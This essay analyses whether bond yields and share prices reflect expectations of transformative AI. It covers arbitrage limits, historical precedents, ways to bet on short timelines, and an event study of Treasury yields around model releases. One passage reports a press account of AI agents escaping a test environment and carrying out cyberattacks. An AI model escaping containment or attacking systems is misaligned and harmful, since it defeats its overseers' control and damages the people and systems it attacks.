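Insider-trading laws slow the movement of confidential information into prices. In the US, an employee who learns that an unreleased model is much better than expected may break these laws by buying their employer's shares, and sometimes by buying another company's. In the 1920s, when insiders could trade more freely, shares in the oil company Sinclair Consolidated and its largest competitors hardly reacted to most public news that should have affected their profits, apparently because insiders had already traded on it.

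These rules apply to secret facts, however, and a belief in short timelines is usually an opinion. An employee who publicly says that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 can bet on it like anyone else. The rules might therefore explain why prices don't reflect a particular test result, but they are a much weaker explanation for why prices wouldn't reflect a widespread belief among AI researchers.

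Investors' short horizons are a more convincing reason. According to Mowshowitz, many traders at Jane Street, a large trading firm, already knew the arguments about AI in early 2023, but these made almost no difference over the period of a typical trade. The hedge-fund trader wrote that interest-rate markets ignore even events that everyone knows are coming, such as a contentious election, until a year or two beforehand. Another commenter on LessWrong tried to bet on higher interest rates in December 2032 through futures, contracts that pay out based on interest rates on a given date. He lowered his asking price for nearly two months without finding a buyer, concluded that nobody was paying attention to that contract, and eventually settled for contracts ending in 2029.

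Some investors hold bonds for thirty years, but often for reasons unrelated to forecasting. A pension fund that has promised payments in 2055 buys bonds that mature around then. The fund would owe nothing if humanity went extinct before 2055, but its regulator would be unlikely to accept that possibility as a reason to hold fewer bonds.

In theory, even traders with short horizons should price in AI's long-run effects if everyone expects later buyers to take AI seriously. A trader who plans to sell a thirty-year bond next year cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares about the one after. But if traders doubt that others will change their minds soon, even someone convinced of short timelines has reason to wait. This is one of the limits to arbitrage, and it makes Jim's argument more plausible than it would be if it relied on traders' ignorance alone.

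### Who would pay for a forecast

Traders also need a reason to investigate AI timelines. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed why prices cannot reflect all available information if information costs money to gather. If prices did reflect it all, anyone could learn the information for free by looking at them. Nobody would then pay for research, and without research the information could not get into prices.

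In their model, some traders pay a fixed cost to learn about an asset's future return, while others only watch its price. Random buying and selling keeps the price from revealing everything the informed traders know. As more people pay for the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of having it shrinks. People stop buying it when the advantage only just covers the cost. The more expensive the information is, the fewer people buy it and the less the price reveals.

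A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* made a related argument about extinction. The commenter wrote that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% just to know whether to spend their savings now. By contrast, analysts can earn money from share prices by working out which company is worth more than another.

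The potential profit is larger than this suggests. If investors see a 1% chance that money will be worthless within thirty years, and the true chance is 10%, a thirty-year zero-coupon bond should be about 9% cheaper. A fund that shorted $1 billion of these bonds would gain roughly $90 million once other investors agreed, which would pay for a lot of research.

But the gain might take years to arrive. Spread over ten years, it comes to less than 1% a year, while the rise in real yields during 2022 would have lowered the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon inflation-linked bond by about 45%. A forecaster could be right about AI and still lose their job because of an inflation surprise. It is also doubtful that any amount of spending on research could distinguish 1% from 10%, whereas Grossman and Stiglitz assume that people who pay for information get some.

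Investors seem to doubt that they can judge the overall level of prices, even for ordinary assets. Hartzmark and Sussman (2025), in *Price Agnostic Demand*, gave online participants, MBA students and professional asset managers information about economic fundamentals, but not the current level of the stock market. None of the groups could identify prices that were extremely far from the real ones. When asked directly, the professionals did not think anyone could reliably estimate the market's level from information.

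The experiments concern shares, but investors in long-term bonds have a similar problem. If traders don't know what the thirty-year real yield should be, they won't notice that it is a percentage point too low because it doesn't reflect AI. They may still be good at comparing one asset with another, which is easier and is what most of them are paid to do.

### Lithium shares before the hydrogen bomb test

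Share prices have sometimes reflected secrets very quickly. Chow and colleagues mention that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before anyone had published definitive information. They also mention that Alchian worked out from share prices that the hydrogen bomb contained lithium. His original paper no longer exists, so Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study using the series of tests that began with the Bravo explosion in March 1954.

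In an interview quoted in *Explosive returns* (2024), Alchian recalled that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose from about $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. He circulated his paper in January, the test followed, and the price then stabilised. By his account, the shares rose before the test, whereas Chow and colleagues place the rise after the announcement of the tests.

A rise in the months before the test suggests that people who knew something about the bomb, or about the demand for lithium, were already buying, or that others had guessed correctly, whereas a rise after an announcement would show how investors interpreted public news. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested Alchian's finding more rigorously and confirmed it, although the results depend somewhat on the period he used to estimate the shares' normal returns.

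Lithium was a much easier case for markets than transformative AI. Some people already knew the answer, the profits would come soon, and investors could compare one small company with producers of other metals. The case gives good reason to think markets could discover which AI company has the best unreleased model, or which chipmaker is about to receive a large order, but much less reason to think they could discover the year in which AI will transform the economy.

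### Bond markets before the First World War

A closer parallel is the outbreak of a major war, which affects the whole economy and can be discussed for years before it happens. The historian Niall Ferguson (2006) used weekly commentaries and news articles to study how the risk of war affected government bond yields in the seventy years before the First World War. People had long speculated about a great European war, but in Ferguson's account, investors in London showed little alarm until the last week of July 1914, nearly a month after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, and investors who had waited could no longer sell there.

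One surprise isn't enough to tell whether investors ignored the risk of war or correctly thought it was small. Europe had come through several earlier crises without a general war, and in early July most diplomats did not expect one either. If war really was unlikely until Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July, investors were right to react late.

The episode is still a reason to doubt that yields can forecast transformative AI. Bond investors can be calm a few weeks before an economic catastrophe, even in a large market full of well-connected people. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, yields might give no more warning than they did in 1914.

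### Shares in January and February 2020

Critics of the 2023 post mentioned Covid more often than any other precedent. On 26 January 2020, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people should be worried about the new coronavirus. By 6 February, some members of that community were discussing what to buy in case they could not leave home for weeks. Mowshowitz points out that US shares did not peak until about 20 February. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, then lost about a third of its value in less than five weeks.

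But investors may have had good reason to wait. One commenter had thought that the market reacted late, but changed his mind after looking at daily case numbers. 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Until then, governments might still have contained the virus. Even the community that worried early was far from certain. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant thought it more likely than not that Covid would kill over 10,000 people.

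*Dinosaur Markets*, a post on an investing blog, defended the market on other grounds. In response to complaints at the time that traders who knew nothing about virology were setting prices, it compared them to the professional gamblers who set betting odds. It argued that traders don't need to be experts if they can learn from people who are. This is a fair description of most markets, but it depends on traders knowing whom to trust.

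At worst, shares reacted to Covid about four weeks late. That is a serious failure for a market supposed to react to news within minutes, and early sellers avoided large losses. But once the virus had spread, daily case counts quickly convinced everyone else. The claim about AI is that prices could lag for years. Covid would support that claim only if AI progress produced no equally convincing evidence in the meantime.

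### What investors had heard by 2026

In early 2023, many bond traders had plausibly never heard of AI timelines, although tmychow argued even then that many people in financial markets were already thinking about these issues. By September 2026, the ignorance Jim described was much less plausible. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening*, an article for bond investors, reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower AI development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had endorsed the call. It discussed AI systems that build their own successors, and an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and carried out cyberattacks. It also mentioned a researcher who saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

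The article then advised investors to worry about inflation, oil prices and government borrowing instead. It joked that bond investors can easily price a ten-year risk, but did not try to price this one. A 10% chance that money will be worthless within ten years should add about 1.1 percentage points to a ten-year yield. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 5% that week, so the researcher's estimate would account for about a fifth of the yield. A bond investor who took the estimate seriously would worry about this risk at least as much as about oil prices.

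Central bankers were discussing AI too, though usually with milder effects in mind. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, a 2026 newsletter, describes Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, as a believer in AI who had said the year before that it would make almost everything cheaper. The newsletter calls this belief the best explanation for his vote to leave interest rates unchanged while inflation was far above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Anyone who trades on the central bank's next move therefore has to consider how AI will affect prices over the next few years, but doesn't need a view on extinction or 30% growth.

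Jim's argument therefore has to be weakened. Traders have clearly heard that AI insiders expect enormous changes, but many may never have put a probability on those changes or worked out what they imply for a thirty-year bond. Competition should correct this oversight more easily than a failure to discover an obscure idea on an internet forum, because a trading firm only has to take seriously something its clients have already read in the financial press.

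### Why investors might disagree with insiders

Investors may also have heard the insiders and disagreed. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most AI experts, when surveyed, think artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) is much more than five or ten years away. It says the same of most superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. An investor who relied on these surveys would reject short timelines without having overlooked expert opinion.

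The post adds that some well-known people who now predict very short timelines have made similar predictions before that proved wrong. Heads of AI companies also have a financial interest in such predictions, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon transform the economy. Amodei's call for slower development is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, since a slowdown could cost his company money. However, warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also help sell it.

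Self-selection is a further problem, even among insiders with nothing to sell. Mowshowitz notes that the people who think most about a new technology tend to include those most taken in by the hype, so we should expect them to overestimate its impact on average. People who believe AI will soon transform the world are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and may be more likely to stay, so their shared belief is weaker evidence than if they had all joined as sceptics.

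But insiders also know more about the technology than anyone else, and Mowshowitz himself expected investors to react too slowly at every stage. In January 2023, he wrote that he would be very surprised if prices fully reflected AI's impact by the end of 2024. His position is consistent, because insiders can be too optimistic on average and investors can still react too slowly.

The sceptical post also cites the stock market's apparent rejection of short timelines as evidence, alongside the surveys of experts. The two may not be independent. If investors reject short timelines because most experts do, share prices and bond yields reflect the same opinion as the surveys, and treating them as separate evidence would count that opinion twice.

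## The case that betting on short timelines does not pay

Someone can believe that transformative AI is coming soon, expect it to raise interest rates, and still see no point in betting on it. Money won shortly before everyone dies or becomes enormously rich may not be worth much. If most believers think this way, yields could stay low even if they are right about AI.

Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the bet. People who expect short timelines can bet on higher interest rates or borrow while rates are low, as Chow and colleagues suggested in 2023, or they can save less and spend more.

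### How to act on a belief in short timelines

The most direct bet is to short long-term bonds. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If yields have risen by then, the bond costs less and the short seller keeps the difference.

Large investors can make the same bet with futures, which require only a deposit. Individuals can use exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of bonds and trade like shares. Chow and colleagues mention LTPZ, a fund of long-term TIPS that a trader could short. They also mention three funds that short ordinary long-term Treasury bonds: TBF, TBT (which doubles the bet) and TTT (which triples it). Shorting LTPZ is a bet on real yields. The other three funds depend on nominal yields, so they can also lose money when investors start to expect less inflation.

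A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when yields rise by one percentage point. LTPZ had a duration of 20 years, so Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-point rise in yields would lower its value by 60%. This estimate is too high, because each further rise in yields takes less off the price. A twenty-year zero-coupon bond would lose about 45%. Chow and colleagues also estimated that a three-point rise in yields would take about $1 trillion off the total value of Treasury bonds with more than ten years left, which gives an idea of how much traders could win.

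Shorting costs money while the trader waits. The short seller owes the bond's interest to whoever lent it, plus the inflation adjustment if it is a TIPS, but earns interest on cash. If the bond yields 5% and cash earns 4%, the position costs 1% a year plus fees. TBT and TTT can also lose money when bond prices swing back and forth, because they aim to return two and three times the opposite of each day's price change. If bonds rise 5% one day and return to their original price the next, TTT loses almost 3%.

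Another way to bet on higher rates is to borrow for a long time at a fixed rate, which for most people means a thirty-year mortgage. If interest rates rise, the borrower keeps paying the old rate, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody collects the rest of the debt. But the borrower needs a house and a steady income, and pays a higher rate than the government does. A $100,000 mortgage at 6% costs about $600 a month. If the world ended after ten years, the borrower would have paid about $72,000 and would still owe about $84,000. The benefit is smaller than it sounds, because the borrower has to make payments for as long as the world lasts.

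Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing to fund work such as AI safety research can be worthwhile for philanthropists even if investors never change their minds about AI, because the benefit comes from using the money now.

Anyone with savings can bet on short timelines by spending more now. Suppose you have $2 million to live on for forty years, savings earn nothing after inflation, and there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in ten years. Without that risk, you would spend $50,000 a year. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, the best plan is to spend $80,000 a year for the first ten years and $40,000 a year after that if humanity survives. This bet needs no counterparty, and you benefit immediately. But the benefit is only equivalent to spending about 5.6% more every year, and if humanity survives, you will have to live on half as much as in the first ten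 years.

### Why the winnings might be worthless

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, accepts for the sake of argument that transformative AI will either kill everyone or make everyone very rich. He argues that a bet on short timelines then ties up an investor's money until the money no longer matters. An investor who understands this will spend a little more instead of betting.

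He illustrates this with an imaginary machine that takes $1 and, at some unknown date, pays out $100 plus fair compensation for the delay. A patient investor would value this opportunity at $99 today. Now suppose the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives, when its owner has no use for the money. Nobody would buy the machine the day before the payout, so anyone who bought it earlier could not resell it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, which makes the machine worthless today, even to someone who knows exactly what it will do.

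This is correct if AI causes extinction, but not necessarily if it makes people rich. With logarithmic utility, a dollar won when you are twenty times richer is worth a twentieth of a dollar now. The machine's $100 is then worth $5 to you today, which still justifies putting in $1. But with γ at 2, a dollar won then is worth only a four-hundredth of a dollar now, so the $100 is worth 25 cents and the bet is not worth making. At 30% growth, it takes a little over eleven years to become twenty times richer, so money won early in a boom would keep much more of its value.

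A commenter on Jakob's post similarly suggested that even very rich people might care about having a thousand times more than their neighbours. Jakob replied that if money stays valuable after transformative AI, people have no reason to save less beforehand, and the original argument about interest rates fails too. This reply works only if money keeps nearly all its value. If a dollar loses 95% of its value, people have good reason to save less, but a bet that multiplies their money by a hundred is still worth making.

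The machine also differs from a short sale because you have to pay for it first. A short seller receives money at the start and owes a bond later, much like a borrower. If money is going to become worthless, that should be an excellent deal, but short sellers usually cannot spend the money they receive. Their broker keeps it as collateral and asks for more in case bond prices rise. Jakob's objection therefore applies to short selling mainly because of collateral, and it does not apply to a loan that the borrower can spend.

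Lenders limit how much people can borrow this way. Banks want a house or a reliable income as security for a thirty-year loan, and they would have no reason to make one if they expected the world to end. Believers in short timelines can therefore borrow only as much as their ordinary finances allow, however confident they are.

They could also move interest rates by spending their savings, but Jakob argues that there are far too few of them. He estimates that the world's balance sheets total $500 trillion or more, and that annual saving is between a quarter and a third of global GDP, which was about $100 trillion when he wrote. If a million people each spent an extra $30,000 a year, like the saver in the example above, global saving would fall by only about 0.1%. Jakob thinks that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving before interest rates moved, and that even the richest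 investors would struggle to spend enough to affect them.

Professional investors have even less reason to act. One commenter replied to Chow and colleagues that most traders manage other people's money. A trader who advised clients to withdraw their savings and enjoy them would lose their business.

### Saving for the world that survives

Some people would not spend more even if they expected extinction. One commenter on the 2023 post compared the situation to a card game that you will lose unless you draw one particular card. The best strategy, known as playing to your outs, is to assume you will draw it, because otherwise nothing you do matters. By this analogy, people should keep saving for a future in which humanity survives.

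In the commenter's example, there is a 50% chance that the world will end tomorrow. Alice can receive $1 million today if she agrees to hand over a holiday home worth $1.5 million the day after tomorrow. If the world survives, she loses $500,000. If it ends, she is dead whether or not she took the deal, so she gains nothing. On average, she loses $250,000. The deal seems to earn her $250,000 only if the $1 million counts as a gain even when the world ends, because she gives up $750,000 on average.

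The two calculations differ on whether the million dollars is worth anything to Alice before the world ends. With one day left it probably isn't, since she can hardly enjoy that much money in a day. With ten years left, she could work less, travel or give the money away, all of which would be worthwhile even if the world then ended. So the card-game argument is convincing when extinction is imminent, but it is a poor guide to saving over a decade.

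People may also save for others. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin notes that his argument about death assumes people do not want to leave money to anyone. Extinction would leave no heirs, but parents who see a 50% chance of it may still save in case their children survive. Such parents would respond less to the risk than a model of selfish savers suggests, although they would have no reason to ignore it.

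### Winning before transformative AI arrives

A trader who shorts bonds makes money as soon as yields rise, which can happen before transformative AI arrives if enough other people change their minds about timelines while money is still useful. Chow and colleagues describe two ways this trade could fail. Yields might fall first and force the trader out, or AI might become dangerous so suddenly that markets have no time to react. They argue that anyone who refuses to bet for the second reason must believe both that AI will advance extremely fast at the end and that markets will be very slow to notice.

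Jakob accepts that such a bet could pay, but he now sees it as a bet on how consumers will react rather than on AI timelines. To win, the bettor needs most consumers to realise that timelines are short while there is still time to enjoy the money, and to respond by saving less. Consumers who fear losing their jobs might save more instead. In Caleb Maresca's model, the subject of Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), interest rates fall as growth accelerates, so short sellers could lose despite being right about AI.

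He also compares the trader to someone at a racecourse who knows it will burn down tomorrow and bets that few people will be betting there the day after. The bet is correct, but nobody will be left to pay out, and anyone who believes the warning will refuse to buy the ticket. The comparison is misleading for bonds because a short seller doesn't have to sell the bet to another believer. When yields rise, existing bondholders lose money, and short sellers can buy bonds from them at the lower price. Futures exchanges also collect money from the losing side every day and pay it to the winners.

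But something still has to make yields rise, and believers in short timelines may all be waiting for each other to trade. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) shows that when traders have short horizons, private news of a distant event can reach the price only through an unbroken chain of informed traders, each expecting the next to push the price up before their own horizon ends. Informed traders therefore wait to act until the event is close enough.

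Suppose each trader can wait one year, and each year there is an 80% chance that another informed trader will arrive. The chance that the chain of traders remains unbroken is 51% over three years and 11% over ten. The last trader in a chain betting on ordinary news can count on the price being right once the event happens, but the last trader betting on extinction has to close the bet beforehand. That chain must therefore end with somebody who wants to sell bonds for another reason, such as a saver who has decided to spend the money.

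Yields can also rise for reasons other than AI. Thirty-year real yields rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, so short sellers could close their positions at higher yields even if no one else came to share their timelines. This kind of luck can make a trade profitable, but investors who expect short timelines can't plan on it.

### How early yields would have to rise

Suppose you are certain that humanity will be extinct in ten years. You earn and spend $50,000 a year, and you have $100,000 in savings. You could use the savings to spend an extra $10,000 each year, or bet them all on rising yields and spend the winnings in the time left.

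The table compares the two plans using logarithmic utility. A figure above 100% means the bet gives you more satisfaction than spreading your savings over the ten years. In the middle column, your savings grow by 45%, which is what you would gain if you shorted twenty-year zero-coupon bonds without leverage and yields then rose by three percentage points. In the last column, they grow by 150%, which would require a position more than three times as large. Both columns ignore the cost of holding the bet.

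| Years left when yields rise | Savings grow by 45% | Savings grow by 150% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 137% |
| 5 | 125% | 190% |

The smaller bet would be as good as spending the money if yields rose about two years before the end, and the larger bet would be if they rose about one year before. That is less demanding than you would expect from Jakob's argument. But you would also have to be confident that yields would rise. If there is only a 50% chance that they rise five years before the end, and your money is otherwise wasted, even the larger bet is slightly worse than spending.

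The gain from a short position without borrowed money is also limited, because a bond can't lose more than its whole price. Twenty-year zero-coupon bonds would fall by 45% if investors came to believe there was a 45% chance that money would be worthless within twenty years. A gain that large would require much of the market to take AI very seriously, and it would still not double your money.

A trader with logarithmic utility should find it very appealing to end up with more than $10 million and three years of normal life left, though a commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues doubted that many people would. For the person in the example, winning $10 million would be worth about seven times as much as spending their $100,000 over the decade. But it is very hard to turn $100,000 into $10 million by shorting government bonds.

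### What happens to a trader who is right too early

Borrowing increases the bet's potential profit, but it also means a temporary loss can end the bet. Suppose a trader has $100,000 and shorts $300,000 of twenty-year zero-coupon inflation-linked bonds. If real yields rise by three percentage points, the trader makes about $135,000 before holding costs.

Now suppose that yields fall by one point first. The bonds rise by 22%, the trader loses about $66,000, and the remaining $34,000 is only 9% of the value of the position. If the broker requires 25%, the trader must either add another $58,000 or reduce the position to about $134,000. Suppose the trader has no more money and reduces the position, and yields then rise by four points, to the level the trader originally expected. The trader ends up with about $107,500, a profit of less than 8%.

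A fall in yields of just over 1.4 points would have wiped out the trader's money. Thirty-year real yields moved by two points in 2022 alone, so such a loss could easily happen before anyone changed their mind about AI. A lender can't demand early repayment of a mortgage just because interest rates have fallen, so a mortgage borrower would have been in a much better position.

Professional traders can bet more, but usually with other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, study what happens when the investors who supply that money cannot judge a trade and have to go by its recent results. If the price moves further from its correct value, the trade becomes more attractive, but its losses make the trader look incompetent. Investors then withdraw their money just when the trader could use it best.

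In their numerical example, an asset is worth 1, but pessimistic investors have pushed its price down to 0.90. Specialist traders have put all their funds into it. The pessimism then deepens and the price falls to 0.76. Anyone who buys now and waits will make 31%, compared with 11% at the earlier price. But the traders have lost money, so some of their investors leave and the traders have to sell about 4% of their holdings, which helps push the price down further.

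Shleifer and Vishny give the example of shares in American commercial banks, which fell sharply in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialised in cheap shares bought them. The shares kept falling, and many of the funds lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but by then many of the funds no longer existed. Some hedge funds reduce this risk by not letting clients withdraw money for one to three years, though even three years is short for a bet on AI timelines.

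In their model, everyone who trades the asset eventually learns its true value, and the price is certain to be right at a known date. A bet on short timelines is harder to hold because nobody knows when, or whether, markets will come to agree, and the event that would prove the trader right may make the winnings useless. Clients would also have to accept years of losses based on an argument about the end of the world. Another commenter on the 2023 post wrote that a Jane Street trader who wanted to make a multi-year bet on interest rates would have to leave and persuade someone else to provide hundreds of millions of dollars.

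These obstacles apply to many long-term trades and do not always keep prices from changing. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that some investors have money that does not depend on recent performance and can buy more when the mispricing grows. A billionaire with short timelines could hold a modest short position for ten years without needing anyone's approval. The limits to arbitrage explain why a few such investors might fail to correct yields. They are a weaker explanation if a large share of investors share their view, because those investors could push yields up by not buying long-term bonds.

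### Extinction, abundance and ordinary wealth

If AI kills everyone, any unspent winnings are worthless, as Jakob says. The case against shorting bonds is therefore strongest for people who expect extinction with little warning. But that is not a reason for them to keep buying thirty-year bonds. They would do better to spend the money or give it away, and to borrow more if the terms let them use what they borrow.

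If AI makes everyone rich, the value of a winning bet on short timelines depends on how quickly people run out of things they want. A commenter on the forum post *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* guesses that an extra dollar would be worth less after growth accelerated, and that most investors would expect this. That would make a winning bet less valuable, but not worthless.

Jakob himself thinks these two outcomes leave out much of what investors with short timelines expect. AI could transform the economy but make most people only moderately richer, with property rights intact and plenty of things they still can't afford. Winnings would then still be useful, so his objection would not apply, although a leveraged trader could go broke before the bet paid off.

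Jakob concludes that interest rates are best seen as a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe, not of the best-informed investors. This undermines the use of low yields as an expert forecast, since a small group of experts could be right about AI and still have good reasons not to trade against those yields. But the low yields of early 2023 remain good evidence that most savers did not expect to be dead or extremely rich within ten years.

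## The case that bond markets already respond to AI progress

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on the level of real yields, which is hard to interpret because nobody knows what yields would have been without AI. Andrews and Farboodi avoid this problem by studying changes in yields. If investors take transformative AI seriously, long-term yields should move when investors learn something new about it, whatever the level of yields beforehand.

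In the July 2026 version of their paper, they look at 30 dates on which leading AI companies released major models. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They conclude that investors may take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy. The fall is surprising because the Ramsey rule suggests that news of faster AI progress should raise yields.

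### How the event study works

An event study compares price changes around chosen dates with changes at other times. We can learn little from a single date, because other news could explain the change. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a banking crisis can lower Treasury yields on its own. Over many dates, unrelated news should average out, as long as it doesn't tend to arrive at the same time as new models.

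Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. They counted major updates to each company's flagship model, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This gave them one release date in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. They used model releases rather than events such as earnings announcements because a release shows what AI can do, and how quickly it is improving, without revealing much about a company's finances.

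Some people learn about a model before the public does. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and government institutes in the UK and the US tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. To capture some of these leaks, Andrews and Farboodi measure from either 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it.

These windows often overlap. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. A simple average would count almost the same change in yields three times. The paper therefore uses a regression that assumes every release has the same pattern of effects and that the effects of different releases add up. It treats the change in yields on 18 November as the sum of the effects on the day of a release (Gemini 3 Pro), one trading day after a release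 (Grok 4.1), and four trading days after a release (GPT-5.1), plus the effects of any other nearby releases. With enough days like this, the regression can estimate each effect separately. Adding up the effects across the window gives the total change.

They apply this to the Federal Reserve's daily estimates of zero-coupon yields, which cover ordinary Treasury bonds of one to thirty years and TIPS of two to twenty years. Yields follow their usual path until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then start to fall, most clearly at longer maturities. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

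### Testing whether the fall was a coincidence

Yields can easily move by ten basis points in a few weeks for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi check how often arbitrary dates would produce a similar result.

In their permutation test, they pick 30 random trading days, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and run the regression as if models had come out on those days. They do this 5,000 times. If 2% of the random sets show a larger fall than the real dates, the p-value is 0.04, because the test also allows for equally unusual rises. The test assumes that, within each year, a release is equally likely on any trading day. This may not be true, since a company might hurry out a model after a competitor releases one.

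The time-shift test allows for such reactions. It keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases are unrelated to yields, the real alignment should look much like the shifted ones. This test assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight release dates after 7 July 2025. With fewer releases and weaker assumptions, it is less likely to detect a real effect.

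They report results for twelve yields, and testing more yields makes it more likely that one will look unusual by chance. To correct for this, they compare the most extreme change across all the yields with the most extreme change in each random or shifted sample. With windows of 15 days on either side, the corrected p-values are 0.039 for the permutation test and 0.080 for the time-shift test. With 30 days, the corrected p-values are 0.132 and 0.150.

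A p-value of 0.039 means that if releases had no connection with yields, and their timing within each year were random, a result at least this extreme would occur about 4% of the time. The probability that AI moved yields also depends on how plausible such an effect was to begin with, so the p-value does not imply a 96% chance that it did.

Only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. It comes from the shorter window, although Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer one. They note that doubling the smaller of a test's two p-values gives a valid overall p-value for that test, which is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.160 for the time-shift test. So the 30 releases together provide some but not strong evidence of an effect.

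The shorter window is arguably more trustworthy, because most of the fall occurs within it and a longer window lets in more unrelated news. The 2025 versions of the paper already used 15 days, which reduces the concern that the window was chosen after seeing where the fall was.

### Faster and slower progress

A new model can also be a disappointment, so Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. One of its questions is when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. More than 1,900 people have made forecasts.

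Andrews and Farboodi classify 17 of the releases as "faster" because the median forecast moved closer to the present around their release dates, and the other 13 as "slower" because it moved further away. The table shows the p-values for each group, again corrected for testing many yields.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
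| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell substantially around the faster releases but changed little around the slower ones. This strengthens the case for a real effect, because there is no reason to expect coincidental changes in yields to line up with forecasts about AI.

However, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, especially with groups this small. A more direct test is whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most. Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases by each measure and compare the two orders. A correlation of 1 would mean the orders match exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated. With the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value is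 0.003. With the 30-day window, the correlations drop to 0.15 and 0.22, and the p-value is 0.441.

The paper's p-value of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 30 releases as separate observations. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out one day apart, so their windows contain almost the same changes in yields and forecasts. If the two happened to move together in those weeks, the test would count the coincidence twice.

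It is also odd that yields did not rise around the slower releases, since slower progress should raise yields if faster progress lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases may still have been good news in other ways. They cite another Metaculus question, on which the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. But this chance had been above 95% since autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so almost all of the movement comes from 2022 and 2023. Only two of the slower releases date from those years, which is too few to explain the pattern with any confidence.

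### Checks for other news

Andrews and Farboodi ran several checks on the split results, mostly using the permutation test. They first repeated the analysis without some of the release dates, to see whether a few unusual events, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, explained the results. Leaving out any one date made little difference. Leaving out two or three never reversed the fall around faster releases, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

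They also controlled for three measures of other news: how far economic data differed from forecasts, how volatile investors expected the stock market to be, and how positive economic news coverage was. The fall around faster releases remained significant at longer maturities.

Companies might also time releases to coincide with other events that move markets. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, then only from large technology conferences, and then from the dates of inflation, employment and retail sales reports and Treasury auctions. Long-maturity yields fell more around faster releases than expected from these comparisons.

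Yields fell around faster releases in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 when each period was analysed separately. This consistency is reassuring, although 2024 had only three faster releases. Adding 14 release dates from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a similar but less statistically significant pattern.

Corporate bond yields also fell around faster releases, which suggests that the effect is not limited to government debt. But neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use, reacted consistently to either kind of release. Important news about AI should affect Nvidia's shares at least as much as Treasury bonds. The lack of a consistent reaction doesn't rule out an effect on bonds, since share prices depend on both profits and discount rates, but it raises doubt about how much investors learned from these releases.

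### What the fall would mean for growth and extinction

To estimate how much investors would have had to change their minds, Andrews and Farboodi use a simplified model in which one representative consumer owns everything. Leaving out influences unrelated to AI, the forward yield in this model is approximately

forward yield = ρ + γμ + δ − (γ²/2) × n × σ²

The first three terms are the Ramsey rule, where μ is the growth investors expect and δ is the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. The last term represents precautionary saving, where σ² measures uncertainty about long-run growth and n is the number of years the forward yield covers. Uncertainty matters more over longer periods because an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

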